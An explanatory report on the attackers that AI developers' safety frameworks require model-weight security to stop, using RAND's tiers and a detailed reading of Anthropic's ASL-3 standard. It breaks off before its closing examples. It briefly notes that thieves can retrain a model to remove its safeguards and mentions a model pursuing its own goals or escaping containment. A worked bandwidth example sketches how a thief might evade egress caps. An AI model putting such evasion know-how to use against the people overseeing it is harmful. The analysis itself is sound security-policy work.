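# Which attackers frontier AI developers' safety frameworks require their model-weight security to stop

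## What does it mean for a safety framework to name its attackers?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build some of the most capable AI models. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous abilities in a model to the protections the company intends to have in place once a model has them. One of these protections is security against theft. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the danger depends both on how the company serves it to customers and on whether someone can steal a copy. No company can stop every possible thief, so each has to decide which ones its security must stop, whether or not the policy states that decision. Some developers write it down, while others only list security measures, so readers have to guess which attackers those measures are meant to stop.

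### What a thief gets

An attacker would want to steal the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because every expensive input to a model goes into producing them: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the file avoids paying those costs again and needs only two more things: computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, the layout of the network, which RAND thought a thief might work out from the weights.

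Someone who steals a model's weights can also get around the developer's safeguards. Many of these run on the developer's own servers, where filters check requests, staff watch for misuse and the company can close an account. They don't apply to a copy running on somebody else's machines. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as the reason for protecting weights, saying that once they are out, people may be able to remove any safeguard "trained into or deployed with the model".

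Nobody can recall a copied file. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about a Meta language model and one from the French developer Mistral.

Model weights are big, running to terabytes for the largest models, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. A developer can therefore keep the weights in a few places and let staff work with them through an interface that makes copying hard. The architecture is much harder to protect, since an engineer can memorize it. So a company could meet a demand for strong weight security, but it is less clear that it could do the same for its other secrets.

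### Where safety frameworks come from

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks that set thresholds for severe risk and explain how they would keep risks below them, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies before the summit, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the three. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies' policies, with Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA among the additions.

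The early policies work in much the same way. A developer tests its models for abilities such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. When a model nears a capability threshold (a stated level of ability that triggers stronger protections), the developer tightens both the safeguards on the deployed model and the security around its weights. As the ability grows more dangerous, the security has to withstand what *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* calls "increasingly sophisticated adversaries".

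The words "robust" and "sophisticated" don't identify any particular attacker. OpenAI promised in its first framework, of December 2023, that security would be "appropriately tailored" to high-risk models, but a reader could not tell whether that meant stopping an amateur hacker or the Chinese Ministry of State Security.

### Secure against whom?

Suppose a developer keeps its weights on a few dedicated servers, and staff can reach them only through a narrow interface. The developer requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, installs software updates quickly, and has an outside team regularly try to break in. RAND recommends all of these measures for a fairly high standard of protection.

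A criminal gang of ten skilled people would probably fail to steal the weights. They might spend a few months looking for an unpatched flaw or an employee they could trick. If they found one, they would still have to get several terabytes out through an interface built to prevent that, past systems that monitor for unusual behaviour.

Now suppose a major intelligence service attacks the same developer. It may already have a stock of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, so fast updates don't help much. It can also intercept communications, send a well-qualified agent to apply for a job, or tamper with equipment on its way to the data centre. There is a good chance that the same controls fail. This case is invented, but RAND found the same pattern when it listed 38 ways of getting at weights and asked experts how feasible each was for different attackers. Eight were rated likely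 infeasible for criminals, insiders and anyone weaker, but likely feasible for leading states' operations. A company that defends only against criminals has no reason to spend money on stopping those eight.

The claim "our weights are secure" is incomplete until the developer says which attackers are in scope and which are not. An attacker is in scope if the security standard requires the company to stop them, and out of scope if the company can meet the standard without stopping them. The company's defences may still stop an out-of-scope attacker, but the company hasn't promised that they will.

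### RAND's five tiers of attacker

"Criminal gang" and "intelligence service" are still loose terms, and RAND's main contribution was to quantify them. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND defined five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with a rough ceiling on staff, time and money. The table gives the 2024 report's definitions as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

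| Tier | Staff | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making untargeted attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
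| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or, for an insider, significant access | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
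| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND ranks operations, not organisations. A strong hacker group counts as OC2 when it is scanning the internet for easy victims. The top cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so the same intelligence service appears at both levels. A company that writes "we do not defend against states" leaves open whether it means OC4 or OC5 operations, even though an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget.

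Budget is also a poor measure of the difference between OC3 and OC4. The budget ceiling rises only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, but OC4 attackers also have legal cover, can tap communications infrastructure, and employ professionals who recruit human sources or break into buildings. RAND adds that a state that has already bought or built an attack for other purposes pays far less to use it again, so an analyst who counts the full price of a working attack on the Chrome browser, perhaps $500,000, might overestimate what the break-in costs that state.

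RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and asks readers to adjust them to the attacker they have in mind. Its experts agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. This is unsurprising, since many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that most of the best-resourced state operations never become public. The table's figures for OC4 and OC5 are informed judgements, based on evidence that tends to understate what these attackers can do.

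### Five levels of security, each with a goal and a benchmark

Each tier of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. An SL1 system can likely thwart OC1 attempts, SL2 most OC2 efforts, SL3 criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL4 most of the standard operations of leading states. The definition of SL5 is weaker: a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations, which RAND thought nobody could yet achieve. None of these definitions is a guarantee. RAND's feasibility scores, which feed into the levels, describe the chance that a single operation succeeds. If twenty gangs try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher.

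Everything above is the *goal* of a level, and the goal says only who should fail. RAND also gives every level a *benchmark*, a list of concrete measures that it estimates to be the minimum for a system that meets the goal. The goal of SL3 fits in a sentence. Its benchmark runs to some forty measures on top of everything in SL1 and SL2, among them restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, and two independent layers of security. (SL4 asks for four independent layers and SL5 for eight.)

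RAND matched defences to attacker tiers by having experts score each attack method from 1 to 5 for each tier, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only widely available protections. If a method scored above 1 for a tier, the defence against it went into the security level for that tier, or into a lower level if a weaker tier could also manage the method. RAND then adjusted the lists of defences over several rounds of expert comment.

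A developer can meet a benchmark and still miss its goal if it forgets a single copy of the weights on a badly protected machine. It can also stop the right attackers without meeting the benchmark, by using measures RAND didn't think of. RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. At the top, some of them thought the SL3 list would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Two companies could therefore both sincerely claim "SL4" and have quite different security.

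As of summer 2026, RAND had not revised the tiers since 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in a report published on 20 July 2026, take both scales from the earlier work and apply the framework to the research know-how behind AI models. They rename the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new set of "insight security levels", but the 2024 weight benchmarks carry over as the new scale's foundation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* likewise takes Security Level 5 as the design target for facilities meant to withstand the most advanced states. A company that cites "RAND SL3" in 2026 is therefore using the 2024 definition, which describes attackers in terms of people, months and dollars.

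### Where insiders fall

Insiders are hard to place on this scale. A researcher with a grudge has little money and no hacking infrastructure, which suggests OC1, but may have direct access to things an outside gang would need months to reach. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because it judges that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. It acknowledges that the defensive measures overlap only partly, and the SL3 benchmark includes both sets.

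SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". A developer that adopts only SL2 has therefore promised no protection against its own staff.

It also means that a company that wants to cover only part of OC3 has no RAND level to cite. Google DeepMind dealt with this by creating its own level, "Security Level 2+", which starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

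"Insider" covers very different people, and one way they differ is how close they are to the weights. An office manager with a company laptop and an engineer who works on the servers that run the model are both insiders, but only the engineer starts near the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. Anthropic has since used this kind of closeness to decide which insiders its standard covers.

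Insiders also differ in whom they work for. Some act alone, out of anger or for money. Others act for someone else, and RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement" (getting one's own person hired). A state-compromised insider is one whom a state has recruited, coerced or planted.

RAND's definitions suggest that an insider controlled by a foreign government is an OC4 or OC5 threat. The OC3 definition describes insiders with fewer resources and less expertise than a criminal syndicate, which hardly fits an engineer backed by an intelligence service. OC4 operations include specialists in human intelligence, and OC5 operations have them too, because each tier has all the capacities of the tiers below it. The SL4 benchmark supports this reading, since it includes an advanced insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests for employees and vetting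 of investors. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it meets SL3 and "covers insiders" while having promised little about insiders whom a foreign government controls.

Leaving insiders out also weakens protection against outsiders. An outsider who steals an employee's password or takes over their laptop appears in the company's systems as that employee. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce this risk.

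### Three ways to write the requirement

A developer can put its security requirement in terms of attackers, in terms of a RAND level, or in terms of controls.

A safety framework that names its attackers states which ones its security must stop and, ideally, which ones it need not stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects models past its first set of dangerous-capability thresholds, took this form in 2025. This approach is candid, because outsiders can read the exemptions and object to them. Its weaknesses are that the requirement depends heavily on how a few terms are defined, and that nobody can check by inspection whether it has been met. An auditor can confirm that a security measure is in place, but whether it would stop a criminal syndicate is a matter of opinion until one tries to get past it.

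A developer that cites a RAND security level is using a definition of attackers that outsiders already share, including their staff numbers and budgets. It may not be adopting the security benchmarks that RAND lists for that level. Google states in a footnote that its levels follow RAND's goals and principles but not the benchmarks. That is defensible, since RAND says the benchmarks should inform security teams rather than overrule them. But a reader who looks up RAND's SL3 benchmarks cannot conclude that Google has met them, because Google decides for itself what it needs to do to stop the attackers at that level.

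The remaining option is to list controls, such as encryption, access rules, monitoring and outside audits, as OpenAI's current framework does. Controls are the easiest thing to verify, and it can be clear when a company has breached the list. But if the list doesn't specify an attacker, there is no way to tell whether its controls are sufficient. A fixed list also becomes outdated as attackers learn. RAND warned that a prescriptive standard can draw a company's attention away from its particular weak points, while a flexible one lets different companies reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires.

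The best requirement would probably combine these approaches by naming the attackers, tying them to RAND's numbered levels and listing the controls that the developer believes are sufficient. Readers could then dispute each step separately. If a company has to pick only one, naming the attackers is the best choice, because it is the only part that readers can't work out from the others. Many different beliefs about attackers could lead to the same list of controls.

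### Who would gain, and who could steal

RAND leaves the choice of level to developers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as answering a conditional question about what it would take if an organisation wanted to protect a given asset against a given adversary. The developer chooses the adversary, and that choice depends mainly on two considerations.

One consideration in choosing which attackers to put in scope is who would gain from having the model. This gain is usually called uplift, meaning how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it. A model that walks a novice through making a known pathogen gives a lot of uplift to novices but little to a state with its own weapons laboratories. The other consideration is who is capable of stealing the weights. Attackers who meet both conditions are the obvious ones to include.

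Google reasons this way about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its threshold covers models that help actors with low to medium resources to cause severe harm. Those actors would gain the most, and Google judges them unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of RAND's OC3. It therefore recommends Security Level 2+ rather than SL3. For cyberattacks, the actors who would want the model and those able to steal it do overlap, since Google accepts that well-resourced states might want it. Google recommends the same level anyway, arguing that automated defences and social adaptation would soften the damage and that heavier security would slow innovation too much. Its recommendation therefore also depends on how well society could absorb a theft and how much the protection would burden the developer.

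However, matching the two lists is reliable only if the thief is also the person who uses the model. Someone who steals weights can sell them, pass them to an ally or post them online, so the model can reach novices who could never have stolen it themselves. How much this matters depends on how likely each sort of thief is to share. A state has reasons to keep a stolen model to itself, a criminal group has reasons to sell it, and an angry employee might publish it out of spite. A developer that exempts an attacker because that attacker has little to gain from the model is also assuming that they won't pass it to someone with more to gain.

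## Which attackers must Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard stop?

Anthropic exempts some attackers on the grounds that they would gain little from a stolen model. Version 2.2 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025. Section 4.2 sets out the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and lists the attackers this covers.

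Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers seven groups of attackers. Five are outsiders without government backing: hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. The sixth is Anthropic's own employees, though a footnote excludes those with access to the systems that process the weights. The seventh is state-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", which the policy describes as "not novel attack chains". A novel attack chain is a sequence of intrusion steps devised for one target.

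The ASL-3 standard excludes two groups of attackers. One is state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through a novel attack chain or by compromising an insider. The other is about ten non-state actors that have a state's resources or backing and can build novel attack chains out of zero-days.

Elsewhere, the policy summarizes the standard as protection against "non-state adversaries". That is roughly right, but the list includes some state operations and leaves out some non-state groups.

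### The list on RAND's scale

The tiers in this table are inferences from RAND's definitions. Anthropic doesn't sort these groups by RAND's tiers, and it cites RAND's 2024 report only as one of several pieces of guidance to follow where appropriate.

| Group | In scope? | Closest tier | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes | OC1 or OC2 | Fairly well, though RAND sorts by resources and not by motive |
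| Criminal hacker groups | Yes | OC2 or OC3 | Well |
| Organised cybercrime groups | Yes | OC3 | Well |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes | Up to OC3 | Well |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | OC3 | Badly, if the team works for a company that hosts the weights |
| Employees | Some | OC3 | Badly, because RAND's tier has no such split |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | OC2 or OC3 | Fairly well |
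| State programmes that target Anthropic | No | OC4 and OC5 | Badly, for cheap targeted attacks |
| About ten non-state actors with state-level resources | No | OC4 | Fairly well |

Overall, the list is close to RAND's SL3. Both the standard operations of leading states (OC4) and their top-priority operations (OC5) are out of scope, so Anthropic gets no credit under the policy for being able to stop only the standard ones.

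State programmes are the hardest to classify as in or out of scope. A government hacking group might target Anthropic using ordinary tools, such as a convincing email to an engineer with well-known malware attached. Targeting Anthropic puts the group out of scope, but not using a novel attack chain seems to put it back in. The policy wrongly equates "non-targeted" with "not novel". RAND avoids this problem by ranking operations by the resources behind them, and the email attack might be no more than OC3 on its scale.

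Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of implementing the standard, leans towards exclusion. It covers "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups" and lists "nation-state attackers" as out of scope. The gap may make little practical difference, because defences that stop a criminal gang's malicious email should stop the same email from a government. But if such an attack succeeds, the gap affects whether Anthropic has broken its promise.

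The activation report also widens the exemption for non-state groups. The policy exempts "about ten" actors, while the report exempts "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors". The security industry uses "APT" for organised groups that break into a network and stay there unnoticed, and it applies the label to far more than ten groups. Many of them work for states, so the policy might exempt them anyway when they target Anthropic. Still, a particular group could be in scope under one document and out of scope under the other, even though both were published in the same month.

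### Does "corporate espionage" include the company that owns the servers?

Anthropic keeps its weights partly on other companies' computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes Anthropic's commitment to stop corporate espionage teams very demanding, because the weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. If one of those companies told its own staff to steal the weights, those staff would be a corporate espionage team. The post concludes that Anthropic probably can't stop them and so is probably in breach of its policy.

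Such a team would be very different from the industrial spies in RAND's OC3, who start with no access to the target. A large cloud company has far more money than those spies and controls the building, the hardware and much of the software.

A later addition to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* tries to reconstruct Anthropic's position. On this reading, the company counts staff at its hosting providers as insiders and the providers' executives as sophisticated insiders, who are out of scope. The author thinks Anthropic probably also expects that a provider would be caught if it tried to steal the weights. This position is consistent, but the author calls treating nearly everyone at another company as an insider "an extreme stretch of the word". Other commenters doubted that any hosting company has a team dedicated to stealing from its business partners.

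The author seems right about the wording, since nothing in the phrase "corporate espionage teams" exempts a company that owns the servers. But the scenario is unlikely, because a provider caught stealing from a customer would lose much more than that customer's business. Anthropic could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the policy that says whether hosting companies count.

### The reason for the exemptions

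The policy puts the excluded groups out of scope "because further testing (as discussed below) should confirm" that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The exclusion therefore depends on the results of that testing. Anthropic doesn't argue here that states are too hard to stop or that stopping them would cost too much.

To see how the test works, one needs the capability thresholds in the policy. There are four of them, in two domains.

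A model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Anthropic compares what these people could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise. Crossing the threshold triggers the ASL-3 Security Standard and a matching standard for how the company deploys the model.

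A model crosses the CBRN-4 threshold if it substantially improves the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". As a working definition, Anthropic asks whether the model could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The company expected this threshold to require a higher standard, ASL-4.

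The remaining thresholds concern AI research. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. This also triggers the ASL-3 Security Standard, and Anthropic must make a written case that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024 (4.2-fold from more hardware, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training). A model reaches AI R&D-5, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, if two years of that growth happen in one, which is a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35). The policy then requires at least ASL-4 security.

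If Anthropic can't rule out that a new model has crossed CBRN-3, it must act as though the model has and apply the ASL-3 standard. It also runs a follow-up assessment to check that the model is well short of the higher thresholds. A model well short of CBRN-4 doesn't help even a middling state programme very much, so there is less reason to worry about a state stealing it, which helps explain the exemption. If Anthropic can't show that the model is well short of the higher thresholds, ASL-3 is no longer enough and the company needs a standard that does stop states. Provided that the tests measure the right dangers, the policy therefore never allows a model that is dangerous in a state's hands to be protected only by security that isn't required to stop states.

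That condition is demanding. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. It listed "Cyber Operations" as a capability to keep assessing and did not specify what protection it might need. A model that was very useful to a government's hackers but useless to its weapons scientists would have triggered neither CBRN threshold. The follow-up assessment covers what a thief could do with the model, so it leaves out a thief who passes the model on.

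### What the 2023 policy promised about states

The policy's first version excluded state attackers less fully. In it, Anthropic (2023) committed to hardening its security so that non-state attackers were unlikely to be able to steal the weights and "advanced threat actors (e.g. states) cannot steal them without significant expense". An appendix described this as "some defense against state-level attackers".

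The original policy already contained parts of the later list, as well as the argument from uplift. A footnote defined non-state attackers as hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, but excluded "a small number (~10)" with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic said that at higher safety levels it would consider measures to avoid strengthening these groups and states, because it expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first.

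The promise about states was quite weak because it didn't say how much counted as "significant expense", and an intelligence service can easily afford a sum that would ruin a criminal gang. RAND's point about reused attacks makes it weaker still, since a state that already has the tools spends little to use them again. But the 2023 wording did at least cover state attackers. Anthropic had to be able to say that it had made theft more expensive for them, and a critic could ask by how much.

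The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped that language and introduced the lists that version 2.2 later kept. It put states that target Anthropic out of scope, whereas the 2023 standard had to make theft expensive for states. The change log, which version 2.2 reproduces, describes this as a clarification: "We have clarified which actors are in and out of scope". That describes the lists accurately but doesn't mention that Anthropic had withdrawn its earlier, though vague, commitment on states.

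The rewrite also changed how the policy described the security measures themselves. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to particular measures for ASL-3. They included:

- sweeping its premises for signs of intrusion
- giving staff access to the weights only through managed interfaces, not by direct download
- requiring more than one person for sensitive actions
- running a dedicated internal team to attack its own systems, with ongoing access to designs and code

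Anthropic drew these measures from consultations with the researchers behind RAND's report and promised to publish a fuller list once the report came out. The 2024 version replaced the measures with goals and broad categories of controls. Anthropic called this "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" and said it would let the company adapt as its understanding improved.

Critics in the AI safety community objected that readers would have to trust Anthropic, which would now decide for itself which measures were enough and then declare that it had met the standard. Some pointed out that the promised fuller list hadn't appeared, although RAND had published in May. Others noticed that the 2023 policy used the word "containment", which covered a model's escape as well as its theft, while the new one referred only to security.

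A good reply to the main objection was that a fixed list of defences might have forced Anthropic to spend money on the wrong ones, because nobody knew in 2024 which would work best a year or two later. The new policy was also more specific than the old one about whom to stop, since it replaced "non-state attackers" with a list that people could debate. At least one critic who had called the new standard too vague accepted this and changed his mind, though he still held that flexible goals need strong outside auditing to be meaningful.

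Both sides are partly right, and they are mostly discussing different parts of the text. The 2024 rewrite listed the attackers more clearly but the controls more vaguely. It also made the standard easier to meet, because companies no longer had to make theft more expensive for states.

### What Anthropic had to show

To claim that it met the ASL-3 Security Standard under version 2.2, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria.

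- Threat modelling: it had to work out how the attackers in scope might reach the weights, using tools such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, and plan how to revise that picture over time.
- Security frameworks: it had to follow recognised industry standards and extend them where they fell short. This covers access to the weights, the safety of the software and hardware used to build models, and monitoring, including traps for intruders.
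- Audits: it had to have plans for checking the design and operation of its defences and for reporting the results to management. It expected these to include independent review and regular attack exercises by well-known outside experts.
- Third-party environments: it had to document how models would meet the same criteria on a partner's systems.

The second criterion also covers staffing. Anthropic expected to need "roughly 5-10% of employees" in security and security-adjacent work. This range measures effort and doesn't directly show which attackers would fail. It was also close to Anthropic's existing staffing. Critics noted that in May 2024, several months before the range appeared in the policy, Anthropic had put the share of its staff in security-adjacent areas at around 8%.

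The company then had to present the evidence in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough and had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. They shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about policy changes. Outside experts could comment, but the safeguards didn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

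Under its framework, if Anthropic couldn't provide ASL-3 security for a model that needed it, the company could use a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If that was impossible, it would delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of comparable or greater ability until the standard was in place. However, the framework let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

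### The activation of May 2025

Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests and some outside testers reported that its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, and it called the step precautionary. It said that it might return to the lower standard if further tests allowed, and that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

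The company reported more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's announcement describes them as aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors", from the first break-in through to the removal of the weights. The activation report groups the possible attacks into six routes:

- compromising employees' devices
- tampering with software or tools from suppliers
- physical attacks, including coercing an employee to help
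- breaking into cloud systems
- turning limited access into wider access
- getting the data out

Most of the controls it describes, such as two-party authorization, are standard practice at security-conscious companies. An employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request at the time. The permission expires automatically. An outsider who takes over one employee's account therefore can't use it to reach the weights without also deceiving or compromising a colleague.

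Company laptops run only software on an approved list, which blocks less sophisticated malware. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature to show who made them. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes. Partners that host the models must have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders.

At the time of the report, 5.2% of employees worked in security and related roles. Anthropic counted this as meeting its commitment, which it narrowly does. If the earlier figure of 8% used the same definition, the share had fallen while the company was preparing for a harder standard. The number of people in these roles may still have risen, because the company was growing.

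Anthropic acknowledged that its work was unfinished and that it still planned on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some staff or systems were still exempt from them. It reported that outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, and that teams simulated attacks, but not how often those attacks succeeded. The report shows that Anthropic did a lot of security work, but not whether the controls would stop a group of ten professionals with a million dollars.

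### How a cap on outbound data slows a thief

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure systems where the weights are kept, a less common control that it calls egress bandwidth control. The control relies on the size of the weights. A password or a customer list can be copied out in a second, but a file of several terabytes takes longer, depending on the speed of the connection.

Here is a hypothetical example. None of the figures come from Anthropic, which hasn't published its limits.

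Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. That is 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits. An attacker has got into the secure systems and can send data out at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second. The transfer takes

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

If the theft starts at three in the morning, it may be over before anybody has looked at the alert. Now suppose the company caps outbound traffic at 50 megabits (50 million bits) per second. The same transfer takes

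16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 320,000 seconds, or about 3.7 days.

If the security team notices the unusual traffic after twelve hours and cuts it off, the thief has about 14% of the file, which is unlikely to be a usable model. The cap gives the defenders days to react instead of minutes, though it doesn't stop the attacker from getting in or starting to copy.

The same arithmetic shows what can go wrong:

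- The cap has to leave room for legitimate traffic. If the business needs to send out 5 gigabits per second, the cap can't be lower than that, and the theft takes 53 minutes.
- A thief might shrink the file first by storing each number less precisely. At a quarter of the size, the transfer under the 50-megabit cap takes about 22 hours.
- A patient thief might send data at a tenth of the cap to avoid attention. That takes about 37 days, and even a criminal syndicate in RAND's OC3 has several months. Against this attacker the cap works only if the company can also spot small, steady leaks.
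- The cap does nothing about a copy that leaves by another route, such as a stolen drive.

A model can send text answers to many customers with the bandwidth needed to move a small part of its weights, so a company could probably set a low bandwidth cap on the machines that hold the weights. But it first has to identify everything else that uses the same connection. Anthropic said that identifying this traffic had already improved its ability to detect intruders.

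In May 2025 Anthropic described its caps as preliminary. It expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft of the weights very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems. It said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. Measures like these would also make theft harder for a state, though the standard didn't require Anthropic to stop one.

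### ASL-4, the standard that was meant to stop states

ASL-3's exemption for state attackers depends on Anthropic having a stronger standard to switch to when a model becomes useful to states. That standard was to be ASL-4, which Anthropic described several times but never wrote out in full.

The earliest description is also the most detailed. In 2023 Anthropic sketched a standard, which it labelled a guess, that would make theft "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even with help from many employees and the model itself. The company suggested the kind of physical security that intelligence agencies use for secret material, and thought the work would need new research and several years of planning. A state operation with many insiders belongs at least in OC4 and probably in OC5, which RAND thought nobody could yet stop.

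Anthropic also committed to defining the capabilities that called for ASL-4, and the tests for them, before training any model that needed ASL-3 protections. In October 2024 it said it was still working on those thresholds. In March 2025 it added CBRN-4 and split its AI research threshold in two, which gave it a list of capabilities that would require ASL-4. In the same update it dropped the general promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels and that it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

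Claude Opus 4 came out less than two months later. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of releasing a model it classed as risky without meeting requirements it had previously promised. The case against Anthropic on the timing of ASL-4 is mixed. It had published thresholds by then, a large part of what it had promised in 2023. But it still hadn't said what ASL-4 security would consist of, and it had changed the rule shortly before the rule would have mattered.

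In version 2.2, Anthropic didn't list attackers for ASL-4 or set criteria like those for ASL-3. For CBRN-4, it said that it expected to need ASL-4 and planned to add more information "in a future update". For AI R&D-5, it said that the ASL-4 Security Standard "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", but that even this might not be enough. It didn't specify whether "state-level" meant OC4 or OC5.

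The promised update never came in that form. The next version Anthropic lists after 2.2 is 3.0, which took effect in February 2026 and replaced the structure that ASL-4 belonged to. Version 2.2 therefore specified which states' attacks Anthropic wasn't promising to stop, but not how Anthropic would stop them once a model became valuable enough for those states to steal.

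## Which insiders count after the May 2025 amendment?

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard includes the company's own employees among the attackers its security must stop, but a footnote exempts some of them. Anthropic rewrote the footnote in May 2025, and the new version exempts a much broader class of employees.

### The old footnote and the new one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, committed the company to controls against "most insider risk". It exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Any other insider, such as an engineer planning to sell the weights, was in scope regardless of access.

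Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) replaced that footnote six weeks later. It commits Anthropic to controls against "basic insider risk" but exempts both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. Anthropic did not change the main list, so "internal employees" still appear among the attackers the company must stop.

The exemption for state-compromised insiders was a smaller change than it seems, because the main text of version 2.1 already exempted state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise". The footnote contradicted the main text by keeping in scope an employee with no special skills who had been bribed by a foreign government. The amendment removed the contradiction by exempting such an employee.

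The exemption for sophisticated insiders matters more, because it covers people acting only on their own behalf. The policy defines a basic insider as someone who "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider either has persistent access to those systems or can request access for a limited time. The definitions depend on access rather than skill, so an engineer who has never broken into anything is a sophisticated insider if her job gives her access to those systems.

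### A recruiter, a researcher and an engineer

Here is how the definitions apply to three invented employees.

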